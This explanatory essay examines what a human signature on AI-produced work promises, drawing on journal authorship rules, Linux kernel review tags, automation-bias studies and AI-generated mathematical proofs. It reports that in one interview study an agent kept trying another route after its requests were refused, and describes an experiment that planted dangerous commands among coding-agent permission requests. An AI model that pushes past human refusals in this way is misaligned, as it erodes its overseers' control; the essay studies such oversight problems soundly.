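A scientist whose name appears on a paper claims to have done some of the research. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, says every author must have contributed substantially to the study's design or its data, helped to write the paper or revise it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone investigates any doubts about the paper's accuracy. A biologist doesn't have to repeat the statistician's analysis, but should know who did it.

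The committee's rules exclude AI systems from authorship because the systems cannot be responsible for a paper, and require authors to disclose how they used AI. Applied strictly, the rules could leave some papers with no eligible author. If an AI system designed a study and analysed the data, a scientist who only checked and approved the result would fail the first condition, no matter how thorough the check was. An editor would have to relax that condition or publish the scientist's name under another label, such as "reviewer".

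The online archive arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, puts more weight on responsibility. Since 2023, its policy has required each author to take full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". In May 2026, its moderators specified the penalty for authors who plainly did not check what an AI system wrote, such as when a paper cites invented references. These authors are banned for a year, and after that they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted.

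The moderators treat a fake reference as a sign that the authors probably didn't check the other AI-written parts of the paper either. This is sensible for a paper that only its authors have had a chance to check. It is harsher on large teams, where one person may have compiled the references and the others had no reason to suspect a fake.

### Signatures that state their meaning

Many journals now print a note on who did what, because an author's name alone doesn't show whether that person ran the experiments or corrected the final draft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required something similar of drug companies since 1997. eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". eCFR's *General requirements* makes each electronic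 signature unique to one person, who may not lend it to anyone else, a rule that the practice at DocX would have broken with every document.

When a batch of medicine is faulty, an investigator can therefore see that one person wrote the test report and another reviewed it. If the reviewer missed an obvious error, nobody has to argue about whether the signature only acknowledged receipt. But a single word such as "review" can still leave it unclear what each signer checked. A reader of BioPharm International, an industry magazine, described an auditor who objected to documents with up to ten reviewers because the company had listed their names and titles but not what each was responsible for reviewing. The magazine answered that the regulations provide little detail on this. Ten people who sign for "review" can each assume that somebody else checked the calculations, as the lawyers in *Lexos*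 did with their citations.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers, have gone further by defining a separate label for each role. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires each patch, or proposed change, to carry a "Signed-off-by" line. The developer adds this line to accept the Developer's Certificate of Origin, certifying that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to submit it under an open-source licence. Anyone who passes on another person's patch adds their own line, so the lines record the route the code took, but they don't certify that it works.

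A different line, "Reviewed-by", covers quality. The reviewer states that they have done a technical review, raised any concerns with the submitter and know of no remaining issue that should keep the patch out. They explicitly give no "warranties or guarantees" that the patch will work. As with the certificate in Rule 11, the signer attests to having checked the work and gives an opinion of it. "Tested-by" means the person has tried the patch successfully, and "Acked-by" can mean approval of only the part that affects the signer's own code.

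### Who may sign for AI-written code?

Under the Linux kernel's guide *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents "MUST NOT" add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of a patch. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The certificate the developer signs doesn't include this duty to review, so a developer who signs off AI code without reading it has broken the project's rules but may not have certified anything false.

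The rule for reviewers was less clear until May 2026. That month, a bot added a Reviewed-by line to a patch. One developer protested, and another asked where the rules forbade it. Ryabitsev (2026) answered on the mailing list that such a line implies agency and is a "binding responsibility" for the change. He also made the practical objection that software copies reviewers in on later emails about the code, which is pointless if no developer reads mail sent to that address. Kozlowski (2026) proposed limiting the line to "a person with known identity" who has done the work, and Corbet (2026) accepted the change on May 25.

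The developers were less successful at getting people to disclose AI use. Earlier in the year they had introduced an "Assisted-by" line, which at first named the AI tool and model version and later just said "LLM" (large language model). By July one developer wanted to remove it, complaining in a message quoted by Pinchart (2026) that many people left it out, that it gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody had a clear use for the information. Pinchart replied that the project's other guidelines still required disclosure.

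Data from a recent version supported the critics. About 10% of its 18,533 changes carried the line, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, therefore couldn't conclude anything from a missing line. Contributors also had a reason not to disclose AI use, because the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* allows maintainers to give AI-generated patches extra scrutiny or lower priority, or to reject them.

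The maintainers decided to drop the line at a meeting in Prague on October 8, 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The headline overstates the change, because maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. Contributors can now explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the permanent record of changes. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the faulty code. This is a loss for anyone studying AI errors, though the record would have been a poor guide anyway because it would have covered only honest contributors.

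Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. For some patches, he directed Anthropic's Claude Code to write the implementation and tests, and ran the performance measurements himself. After he posted the patches, other developers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds, but his code still benefited from reviewers who had not helped to make it.

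### Directing the work or reviewing it

| Signature | What the signer vouches for | What the signer must have done | Where the reader finds the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure affidavit | Content, and personal knowledge of it | Reviewed the records | In the affidavit |
| Engineer's seal | Content and process | Directed the work | In state rules |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificate | Content and the company's controls | Reviewed the report and evaluated the controls | In the certificate |
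| Name on a scientific paper | A share in the work, and accountability for it | Contributed and approved | In journal rules, sometimes a note |
| FDA electronic signature | Depends on the stated meaning | Depends on the stated meaning | Beside the name, in a word or two |
| Linux "Signed-off-by" | Origin | Written the patch or confirmed the right to submit it | In the project's documentation |
| Linux "Reviewed-by" | Process, and an opinion on the content | Reviewed the patch | In the label, with details in the documentation |

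A person who first sees AI-produced work when it is finished can honestly sign as its reviewer after examining it properly, but can't honestly seal it as an engineer, because the seal requires the signer to have directed the work. That requirement brings the signer in early, when a bad choice is still easy to change. But someone who made the main decisions may be slow to see that one of them was wrong, and an outside reviewer has less to defend. For a bridge, it makes sense to want both an engineer who directs the work and an outside reviewer, with a separate signature for each.

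It also matters whether the reader can tell which promise the signer made. A building owner who sees two names on a set of plans may assume that both engineers checked the calculations, when one only confirmed that the drawings were complete.

Spelling out the promise of personal knowledge in the affidavits made robo-signing easier to expose, though it did not stop the practice. Cox could go through the statements one at a time and ask Stephan whether each was true. If Stephan had only put his name on the file, GMAC could have said that his signature never meant anyone had read it.

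## How well do people check AI output before approving it?

Jeffrey Stephan swore to affidavits he had mostly not read. But even someone who tries to check AI output can miss its errors, and a certificate that they checked it is then true but gives the reader little protection. Researchers have measured how often people miss these errors, mainly in studies of doctors and programmers.

### Doctors who see the machine's answer

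Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite evidence against it. To measure it, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the machine. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. Each read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

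The clinicians made 290 mistakes when using the AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), they had diagnosed the scan correctly on their own but gave a wrong answer when the AI did. The AI still did much more good than harm, because it turned 833 wrong diagnoses into right ones.

The share of the AI's errors that the clinicians caught matters more to a signer. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about two thirds of those. When they had been right on their own, a wrong AI diagnosis changed their answer about a quarter of the time. Knee specialists made this mistake least often, an average of 1.6 times each, compared with 4.5 for clinicians with no specialist training.

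The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's errors and told them not to rely on it, especially when it displayed low confidence. Yet the AI misled them most often when its confidence was low. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, calls this study the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. A hospital would probably not buy a product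 that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't predict how well radiologists would do with a real one.

A randomised trial in 2025 tested doctors with written advice, which is closer to what most signers see. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger, since the score also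 covered three cases with sound advice.

### Three hundred thousand signatures in two months

The doctors in these experiments had time to think about each case, but doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had hardly any, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's software flagged claims for tests and treatments that the company didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents.

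Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, received a letter signed by one of Cigna's medical directors saying the test was not medically necessary. He appealed to Cigna and lost, then went to an outside reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been justified. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so its doctors would seldom have learned of their mistakes. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases each had handled.

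Cigna's list was a set of fixed rules, much simpler than a language model. A former executive who helped create it said it picked out claims the company had a right to deny. Even if he was right about most of them, many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the signature indicated to patients that a doctor had done so.

### Programmers who approve commands and code

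Programmers now make similar decisions all day. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer, may ask permission before it deletes a file or installs something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they check plans more carefully than single commands.

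Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught the command when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making that check the default, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but the study observed what people did instead of relying on self-reports.

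*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. Almost as many, 61%, said so among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code and actions need separate checks because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. The sample was not representative, and some developers may have been reluctant to admit carelessness.

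Reviewers of finished code may also become less careful as they gain experience with AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell over the period.

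Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure whether the code had improved. If it had, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it and would have had less to comment on. The drop in comments is therefore weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. Anthropic's planted command avoids this problem because the right answer was always to refuse it.

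### Why reviewers miss errors

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review. A ceremonial review is a formal sign-off, while in a substantive review the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the reasoning and how certain the output is. The paper reports repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the text is fluent enough.

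Fluent text may hide errors from programmers as well as lawyers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse.

People also pay less attention when errors are rare. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that close checking seldom finds anything, which would explain why Anthropic's testers did worse as their sessions went on. A more accurate AI system may therefore get a less careful reviewer. If the system makes one error in 10 items and the reviewer catches half, 5 errors in every 100 items get through. If the system improves to one error in 100 but the reviewer now catches only a tenth, 0.9 get through. The output is still better, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the system.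 The reviewer now removes only 0.1 errors per 100 items, so the signature adds very little.

Many reviewers lack what they need to check more carefully. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, lists what a clinician needs to challenge an AI system: knowledge, authority, time, information and independence. Cigna's doctors had the medical knowledge, but two former company doctors said the claims lacked basic facts about the patients. Developers are short of time, and 69% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

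Refusing usually takes more work than approving, because an approval takes one click while a refusal may require giving a reason and then reviewing the revised version. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners, one of whom refused several requests only to see the agent try another approach to the same goal. People may then keep approving requests because they are tired or have a deadline, even if their trust in the agent hasn't grown.

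People may check more carefully when they will have to answer for mistakes. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023 for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026). The interviewees said that drafting with AI was rarely as hard as making the draft good enough to defend before it went to a client, for instance by finding a proper source when the AI's reference was useless. These accounts are self-reported, but the interviewees had an obvious reason to check, since an embarrassing error could lose a small firm a customer.

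### Which remedies help?

Organisations often respond to poor review by reminding people that they are responsible. This did not help in research on AI-assisted hiring that BrainFacts describes, which suggests that a signature line may not make people careful by itself. Users did better when they saw candidates' ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. The physicians in Pakistan show that training isn't enough either, although there was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course helped a little.

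A randomised trial with 70 clinicians found little difference in accuracy between those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and those who gave their own first. The first group was right 85% of the time and the second 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using only conventional resources. In both AI groups, the AI also wrote a summary of where it and the clinician disagreed, which may have helped clinicians notice mistakes. Deciding first is still useful for a signer because it leaves a record of what the signer thought independently.

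*Showing reasons and sources.* *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports an experiment in which AI models with a built-in bias made diagnoses by hospital clinicians from 13 American states less accurate. Explanations that marked parts of the image did not fix this. Written reasoning did better in another experiment, where physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step argument were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. A reader can test each claim in a written argument, while a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows only which area the model relied on. Similarly, developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who compared the old and new code line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands unread, though they may simply have been more careful people.

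*Withholding doubtful answers.* Using the existing answers rather than a new test, the researchers in the knee study estimated the effect of withholding the AI's output on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. The AI would have spoiled 77 diagnoses instead of 132 and corrected 806 instead of 833, reducing total mistakes by 8.6%. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding helps when the person is more accurate than the AI, but showing everything is better when the AI is more accurate.

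Anthropic and the researchers in Pakistan planted errors to measure how well reviewers caught them. Planting errors could also improve reviewing, because a reviewer who knows that some items are deliberately wrong has a reason to keep looking, but neither experiment tested this.

Anthropic's results suggest that people should approve fewer items in one sitting. People would also need a better way of checking, because even early in a session, about five in six testers missed the dangerous command.

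If two of Anthropic's testers had reviewed the command independently, there would have been about a 25% chance that at least one caught it, and less if they had relied on each other. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, but they have not tested either idea.

The evidence on remedies is limited. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed earlier reviews and found that they mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that most independent tests of human oversight took place under simulated conditions.

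### When review makes good output worse

Reviewers can also reject correct output. In the knee study, the clinicians gave a wrong diagnosis in about 0.7% of the readings where the AI was correct. This did little harm, because they also corrected about two thirds of the AI's many errors.

If the system had been wrong on only 50 of 10,000 scans, clinicians with the same habits would have corrected about 33 of those errors and changed about 70 correct results to wrong ones. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the system is wrong less than about 1% of the time. Clinicians might learn to overrule a more accurate system less often, but its remaining errors might also be harder to spot.

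In the trial with 70 clinicians, doctors working with the AI were not measurably more accurate than the AI alone. A patient might still want a doctor to sign the diagnosis, since somebody has to examine the patient and take responsibility for the decision. But the signature should not imply that the doctor's review made the diagnosis more accurate.

### What can a reviewer truthfully certify?

Reviewers are poor judges of their own vigilance, as the interviews with the knee clinicians show. A reviewer can therefore sincerely state "I reviewed this carefully and was not unduly influenced by the AI" and be wrong. Reviewers also cannot honestly promise that they found every error, since trained doctors missed a third of the errors on a narrow task that they knew was a test.

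A reviewer can truthfully certify that they took specific steps. For example, a lawyer can certify that they opened every cited case and read the passage the brief relies on, and a doctor can certify that they wrote down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. A programmer should say whether they checked only the finished code or also the commands the agent ran, because many programmers check one carefully but not the other.

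*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes an assignment in a chemistry course that produces the kind of records that could support such promises. Students question a chatbot about a food additive, then hand in the unedited conversation, a table of the chatbot's claims, and an audit that records separately whether each citation exists and whether it supports the claim. Anyone who doubts the work can pick a row and repeat the check. The audit is difficult to complete without opening the sources, though it doesn't prove that a student thought hard.

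Timing records can show that a review didn't happen more reliably than they can show that one did. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for any reading of the file, but a long time proves little because the reviewer may have been doing something else. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait between a proposed change and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers commented less.

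An approval rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work was good. Planting errors solves that problem if the organisation also includes sound items, as Lavinda does when testing a chatbot. The sound items show how often the reviewer raises a false alarm. A reviewer who caught 18 of 20 planted errors and wrongly rejected 1 of 100 sound items could report both numbers alongside the signature. Few signers are close to keeping such records. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

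## How can a person sign for work too large or too difficult to check in full?

A reviewer can certify that they opened every source only if they had time to open them all. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who starts five such tasks in the morning may have a working week's output to read by evening.

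Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated "but humans remain involved". Steering a change is much less work than reading it, though. A programmer who rejects an agent's first plan and accepts its second has steered the change, but may not have read the thousand lines of code that followed.

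The quality of the output is also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). So a signer can't assume that an agent that succeeds at one long task will succeed at the next.

Work that was hard to produce can still be easy to check. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that dated from 1939. The counterexample appeared on a Sunday afternoon, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). It is a set of formulas, so mathematicians could check it by calculation. A month later, an Anthropic researcher announced a result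 about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that its readers would struggle.

When there is no quick test, a signer can check a sample, use automated checks, share the work with other signers, or state what nobody checked. The signer can promise something different in each case.

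### Checking a random sample

Suppose an AI-drafted brief has 40 citations, two of them false, and the signer looks up ten at random. The sample has a 30 in 40 chance of missing the first false citation and, if it does, a 29 in 39 chance of missing the second. Multiplying these gives a 56% chance that the signer finds neither.

| Citations checked, out of 40 | Chance of missing both, if two are false | Chance of missing it, if one is false |
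|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 75% |
| 20 | 24% | 50% |
| 30 | 6% | 25% |
| 38 | 0.1% | 5% |

If two of 40 citations are false, a signer would have to check 31 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If only one is false, the signer would have to check 38, and might as well check all 40.

Sampling is much more useful for a large collection of similar items. Suppose an AI system has sorted 100,000 emails by whether they are relevant to a lawsuit, and a lawyer checks 300 at random without finding a mistake. If 1% of the emails were in the wrong pile, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The lawyer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. The lawyer could say nearly the same about a million emails after checking 300. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the lawyer would need to check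 about 3,000 emails without finding a mistake.

The lawyer has to choose the emails at random and recognise a mistake when one turns up. The clinicians in the knee study caught roughly two-thirds of the AI's errors. If the lawyer catches the same share, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of email. If half a percent of the emails were in Portuguese and the system misfiled all of them, the sample would probably contain one or two. A lawyer who suspects this should sample the Portuguese emails separately.

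The lawyer can truthfully certify: "I checked 300 of the 100,000 emails, chosen at random, and found no errors." That is enough if the reader can tolerate some errors that each do little harm. But a random sample will probably miss a single serious error. If one line in a 10,000-line program exposes customers' passwords, a random check of 300 lines has a 3% chance of including it. The signer could miss that line and still be right that the error rate is low. It would be better to read all the code that handles passwords and payments, and sample the rest.

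### Letting software do the checking

A program can check all 10,000 lines, but only for the faults that somebody designed it to find. Software tests, for example, run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over $50 after discounts, and an agent writes code that uses the price before discounts. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding, and then the code will pass. A programmer who can't read all the code should at least read the tests and add some of their own.

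Another AI model can check the work, but the signer needs to know how well it finds errors. Lavinda gave a free version of ChatGPT five sets of chemistry results, each with a planted error. It caught three when she asked for a routine evaluation. It caught the other two only after she added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, a hint that a signer usually won't have. In one of those two, it identified a mistake about units but kept a conclusion that depended on that mistake. This was a small pilot, and stronger models may do better.

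Some automated checkers ask a model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a warning. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that this can't catch an error the model makes every time. Comparing the answer with trusted documents can catch such an error, but someone has to decide how much support is enough. In their example, the documents support three of an answer's four claims, so it scores 0.75. A system that requires 0.85 sends the answer to a reviewer, while one that requires 0.7 would let it through. A person who signs because the checker raised no alarm is relying on the judgment of whoever set the threshold.

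The strictest automated checks are in mathematics. With the proof checker Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that this certifies correctness to a level "considerably *beyond*" what a journal would normally demand (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Readers can also repeat the check. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which acknowledges help from two OpenAI models with some of its proofs, links to the Lean files for its shortest path results.

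The proof checker Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. The signer can then truthfully certify that Lean accepted the proof and that they compared the formal statement with the paper's claim. Most other work lacks a statement exact enough to check this way; "this contract protects the client," for example, can't be written in Lean.

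### Dividing the work among signers

When no one person can assess all of the work, several people can each sign for the part they understand. Division heads often do this for a chief executive who has to sign a Sarbanes-Oxley certification. In a large software system, one programmer might certify the payment code and another the database.

Both certificates could be true and the system could still fail, for instance because the payment code records amounts in cents and the database reads them as dollars. Somebody therefore has to certify that the parts fit together, which means checking that each part supplies what the next one expects and that every part has a signer. In the Kansas City walkway collapse, which killed 114 people, the engineers had thought that the connections were the fabricator's job.

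Even when the parts fit together well, the whole is less certain to be sound than any one part. If five people each sign for one part, and each has an independent 2% chance of missing a serious error, the chance that all five parts are sound is about 90%.

*Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026), a computer science paper, divides up the AI's role in this way, listing in its acknowledgment which of three models helped with which sections and appendices. But its human authors jointly certify that they verified every algorithm, proof and cited result. This is a stronger promise than a divided one if each author checked everything, but if they split the checking, a list of who checked what would tell readers more.

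A divided certificate works only if the recipient accepts it. A court probably would not accept one, since the Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer who wrote only one paragraph of a complaint must still meet Rule 11 like any other signer.

### Saying what nobody checked

A signer can also promise less and state what the promise doesn't cover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did something similar when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR saw the removed evidence, and although readers can't check it themselves, they know which conclusions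 they have to take on trust.

Such a statement helps only if it is specific. If the signer writes "I did not check the translations in Appendix B," a reader who depends on those translations knows to have someone check them. A warning that "AI may have introduced errors" applies equally to every page, so the reader can't tell from it what to check first.

Several computer science papers from November 2026 show how much these statements vary. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) covers everything in one sentence, in which the authors state that they used four models for writing assistance, verified all AI-assisted content and take full responsibility. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) discloses that two AI models helped to check and review the results, but not what the human authors checked, so a reader can't tell whether the models' check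 was an extra one or the main one.

Signers can also promise too much. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) includes two theorems whose underlying ideas its authors developed through discussions with ChatGPT. They certify that they verified the "correctness and originality of all content". They can check a proof line by line, but nobody can search everything ever written for an earlier version of an idea. They could more safely certify that they had searched certain places for earlier proofs and found none.

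A signer could abuse a certificate by narrowing it until it covers nothing. A client who pays for a safety review gets little from a signed list of things the reviewer did not examine. The people who will rely on the work should therefore decide in advance which parts someone must check.

### An algorithm with three human authors

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where the weight of a link might be the length of cable between two towns. Their algorithm always finds one in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either took slightly longer or relied on random choices. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson mentions that his wife,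 Dana, spent about two years on it.

The authors wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They had carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

By signing the paper, these three people therefore certify that they have gone through the argument and are prepared to answer for it, not that they discovered it. Their simplification of the proof makes this more believable, because it is hard to shorten a proof without understanding which steps it needs. It also spares readers the kind of trouble that Abouzaid had with the paper on the six-dimensional sphere.

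But simplifying a proof can introduce mistakes, and readers see only the simplified version. The authors very likely checked that version too, but they describe verifying the proof before simplifying it. Writing "We each checked every step of the final text" would remove the doubt and make clear that all three had checked the whole proof, rather than a third of it each. Other researchers may soon build on the result, and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* already cites it.

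### A proof signed by Claude

Anthropic's paper of December 2, 2026, which carries the name of its model Claude, settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space in a regular way. In a room, a rotation about a vertical axis moves most points but keeps every point of the floor on the floor, so the floor is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain kind on a Hilbert space, a type of space that can have infinitely many dimensions, must have an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at its centre. Claude's five-page paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

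Claude's signature shows where the argument came from, but it doesn't make anyone accountable for it, because a model has no licence or career to lose. The reader has to rely instead on the Anthropic researchers who read and confirmed the proof, and on the formal version in Lean.

Outsiders could repeat the formal check. Go Check Yourself (GCY), a website that audits such proofs, rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three separate checking programs accepted it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) also examined whether the Lean statement was the one mathematicians cared about. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators without invariant subspaces in the 1980s, but on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, so a correct Lean proof about Banach spaces would have added nothing new. The auditors expanded every definition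 in the statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces.

They then removed the condition that the subspace must be "closed", which means roughly that it includes its own boundary. The theorem is false without that condition, and Lean rejected the proof. The audit also names two checking programs that the auditors had not run, so its readers know the limits of what was checked.

Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), a Russian news report, said that the machine check had succeeded and the rest was now up to the scientific community. The proof has been checked and the statement confirmed, so mathematicians mostly still need to understand why the proof works. Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation, and journal review is pending.

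The human confirmation would be more useful if it specified who had read which version. Claude revised one of its earlier papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make the proof clearer, and Anthropic posted the new version in August 2026. A researcher who had confirmed the first version could not vouch for the second without reading it.

A reader who distrusts everyone at Anthropic can still rerun the Lean check on the invariant subspace proof. If Claude signed a company's accounts, the reader would have no such check to run and would need a human signer who had examined the accounts.

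### Should someone who cannot assess the work refuse to sign?

On a strict view, nobody should sign work they can't assess, because the signature would reassure readers without good reason. Refusing to sign can also improve the work, because the people who want the signature may break the work into smaller pieces or have the agent write a formal proof.

But requiring experts to understand a result before they sign it would hold up a lot of good work. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a problem about the limits of algebraic computation that dates back to the 1970s. Both proofs came with Lean versions. The next day, Aaronson, who had covered the problem in a survey of the field, compared their techniques based on "what little I understand so far". Even without understanding the proof, an expert who can read the formal statement could certify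 right away that Lean has accepted a proof of it.

Refusing to sign can also cost more than it saves. Suppose 99 of every 100 reports from an AI system are right, and each correct report is worth $1,000 to a company. Refusing all 100 gives up $99,000 to avoid one error, which makes sense only if the error would do more than $99,000 of damage. An error in a report on the strength of a bridge could easily do that much damage, though one in a report on office supplies probably wouldn't.

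Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a hospital's software, and an AI agent has written a repair that passes every test but nobody on the staff fully understands. A programmer who signed that they had reviewed it would be making a false statement, but leaving the flaw open for a week might harm patients.

The hospital can separate the decision to use the repair from the claim that someone has checked it. The programmer certifies only that the repair passed the tests. A manager with the authority to accept the risk signs the decision to install it and records that nobody has reviewed the code. Whoever maintains the system next will then know that the code still needs review.

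## Do current rules on human oversight ask for more than a name?

Legislators and judges often treat a person's approval as the safeguard against AI errors without saying what that person must do before approving. Most laws on human oversight would not even require a hospital to record that "nobody has reviewed this code." Six questions help show how much a rule demands.

1. *Does it name a particular person?* Thomas Cox could expose robo-signing because the affidavits named Jeffrey Stephan, whom he could question.
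2. *Must that person examine the work?* Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files.
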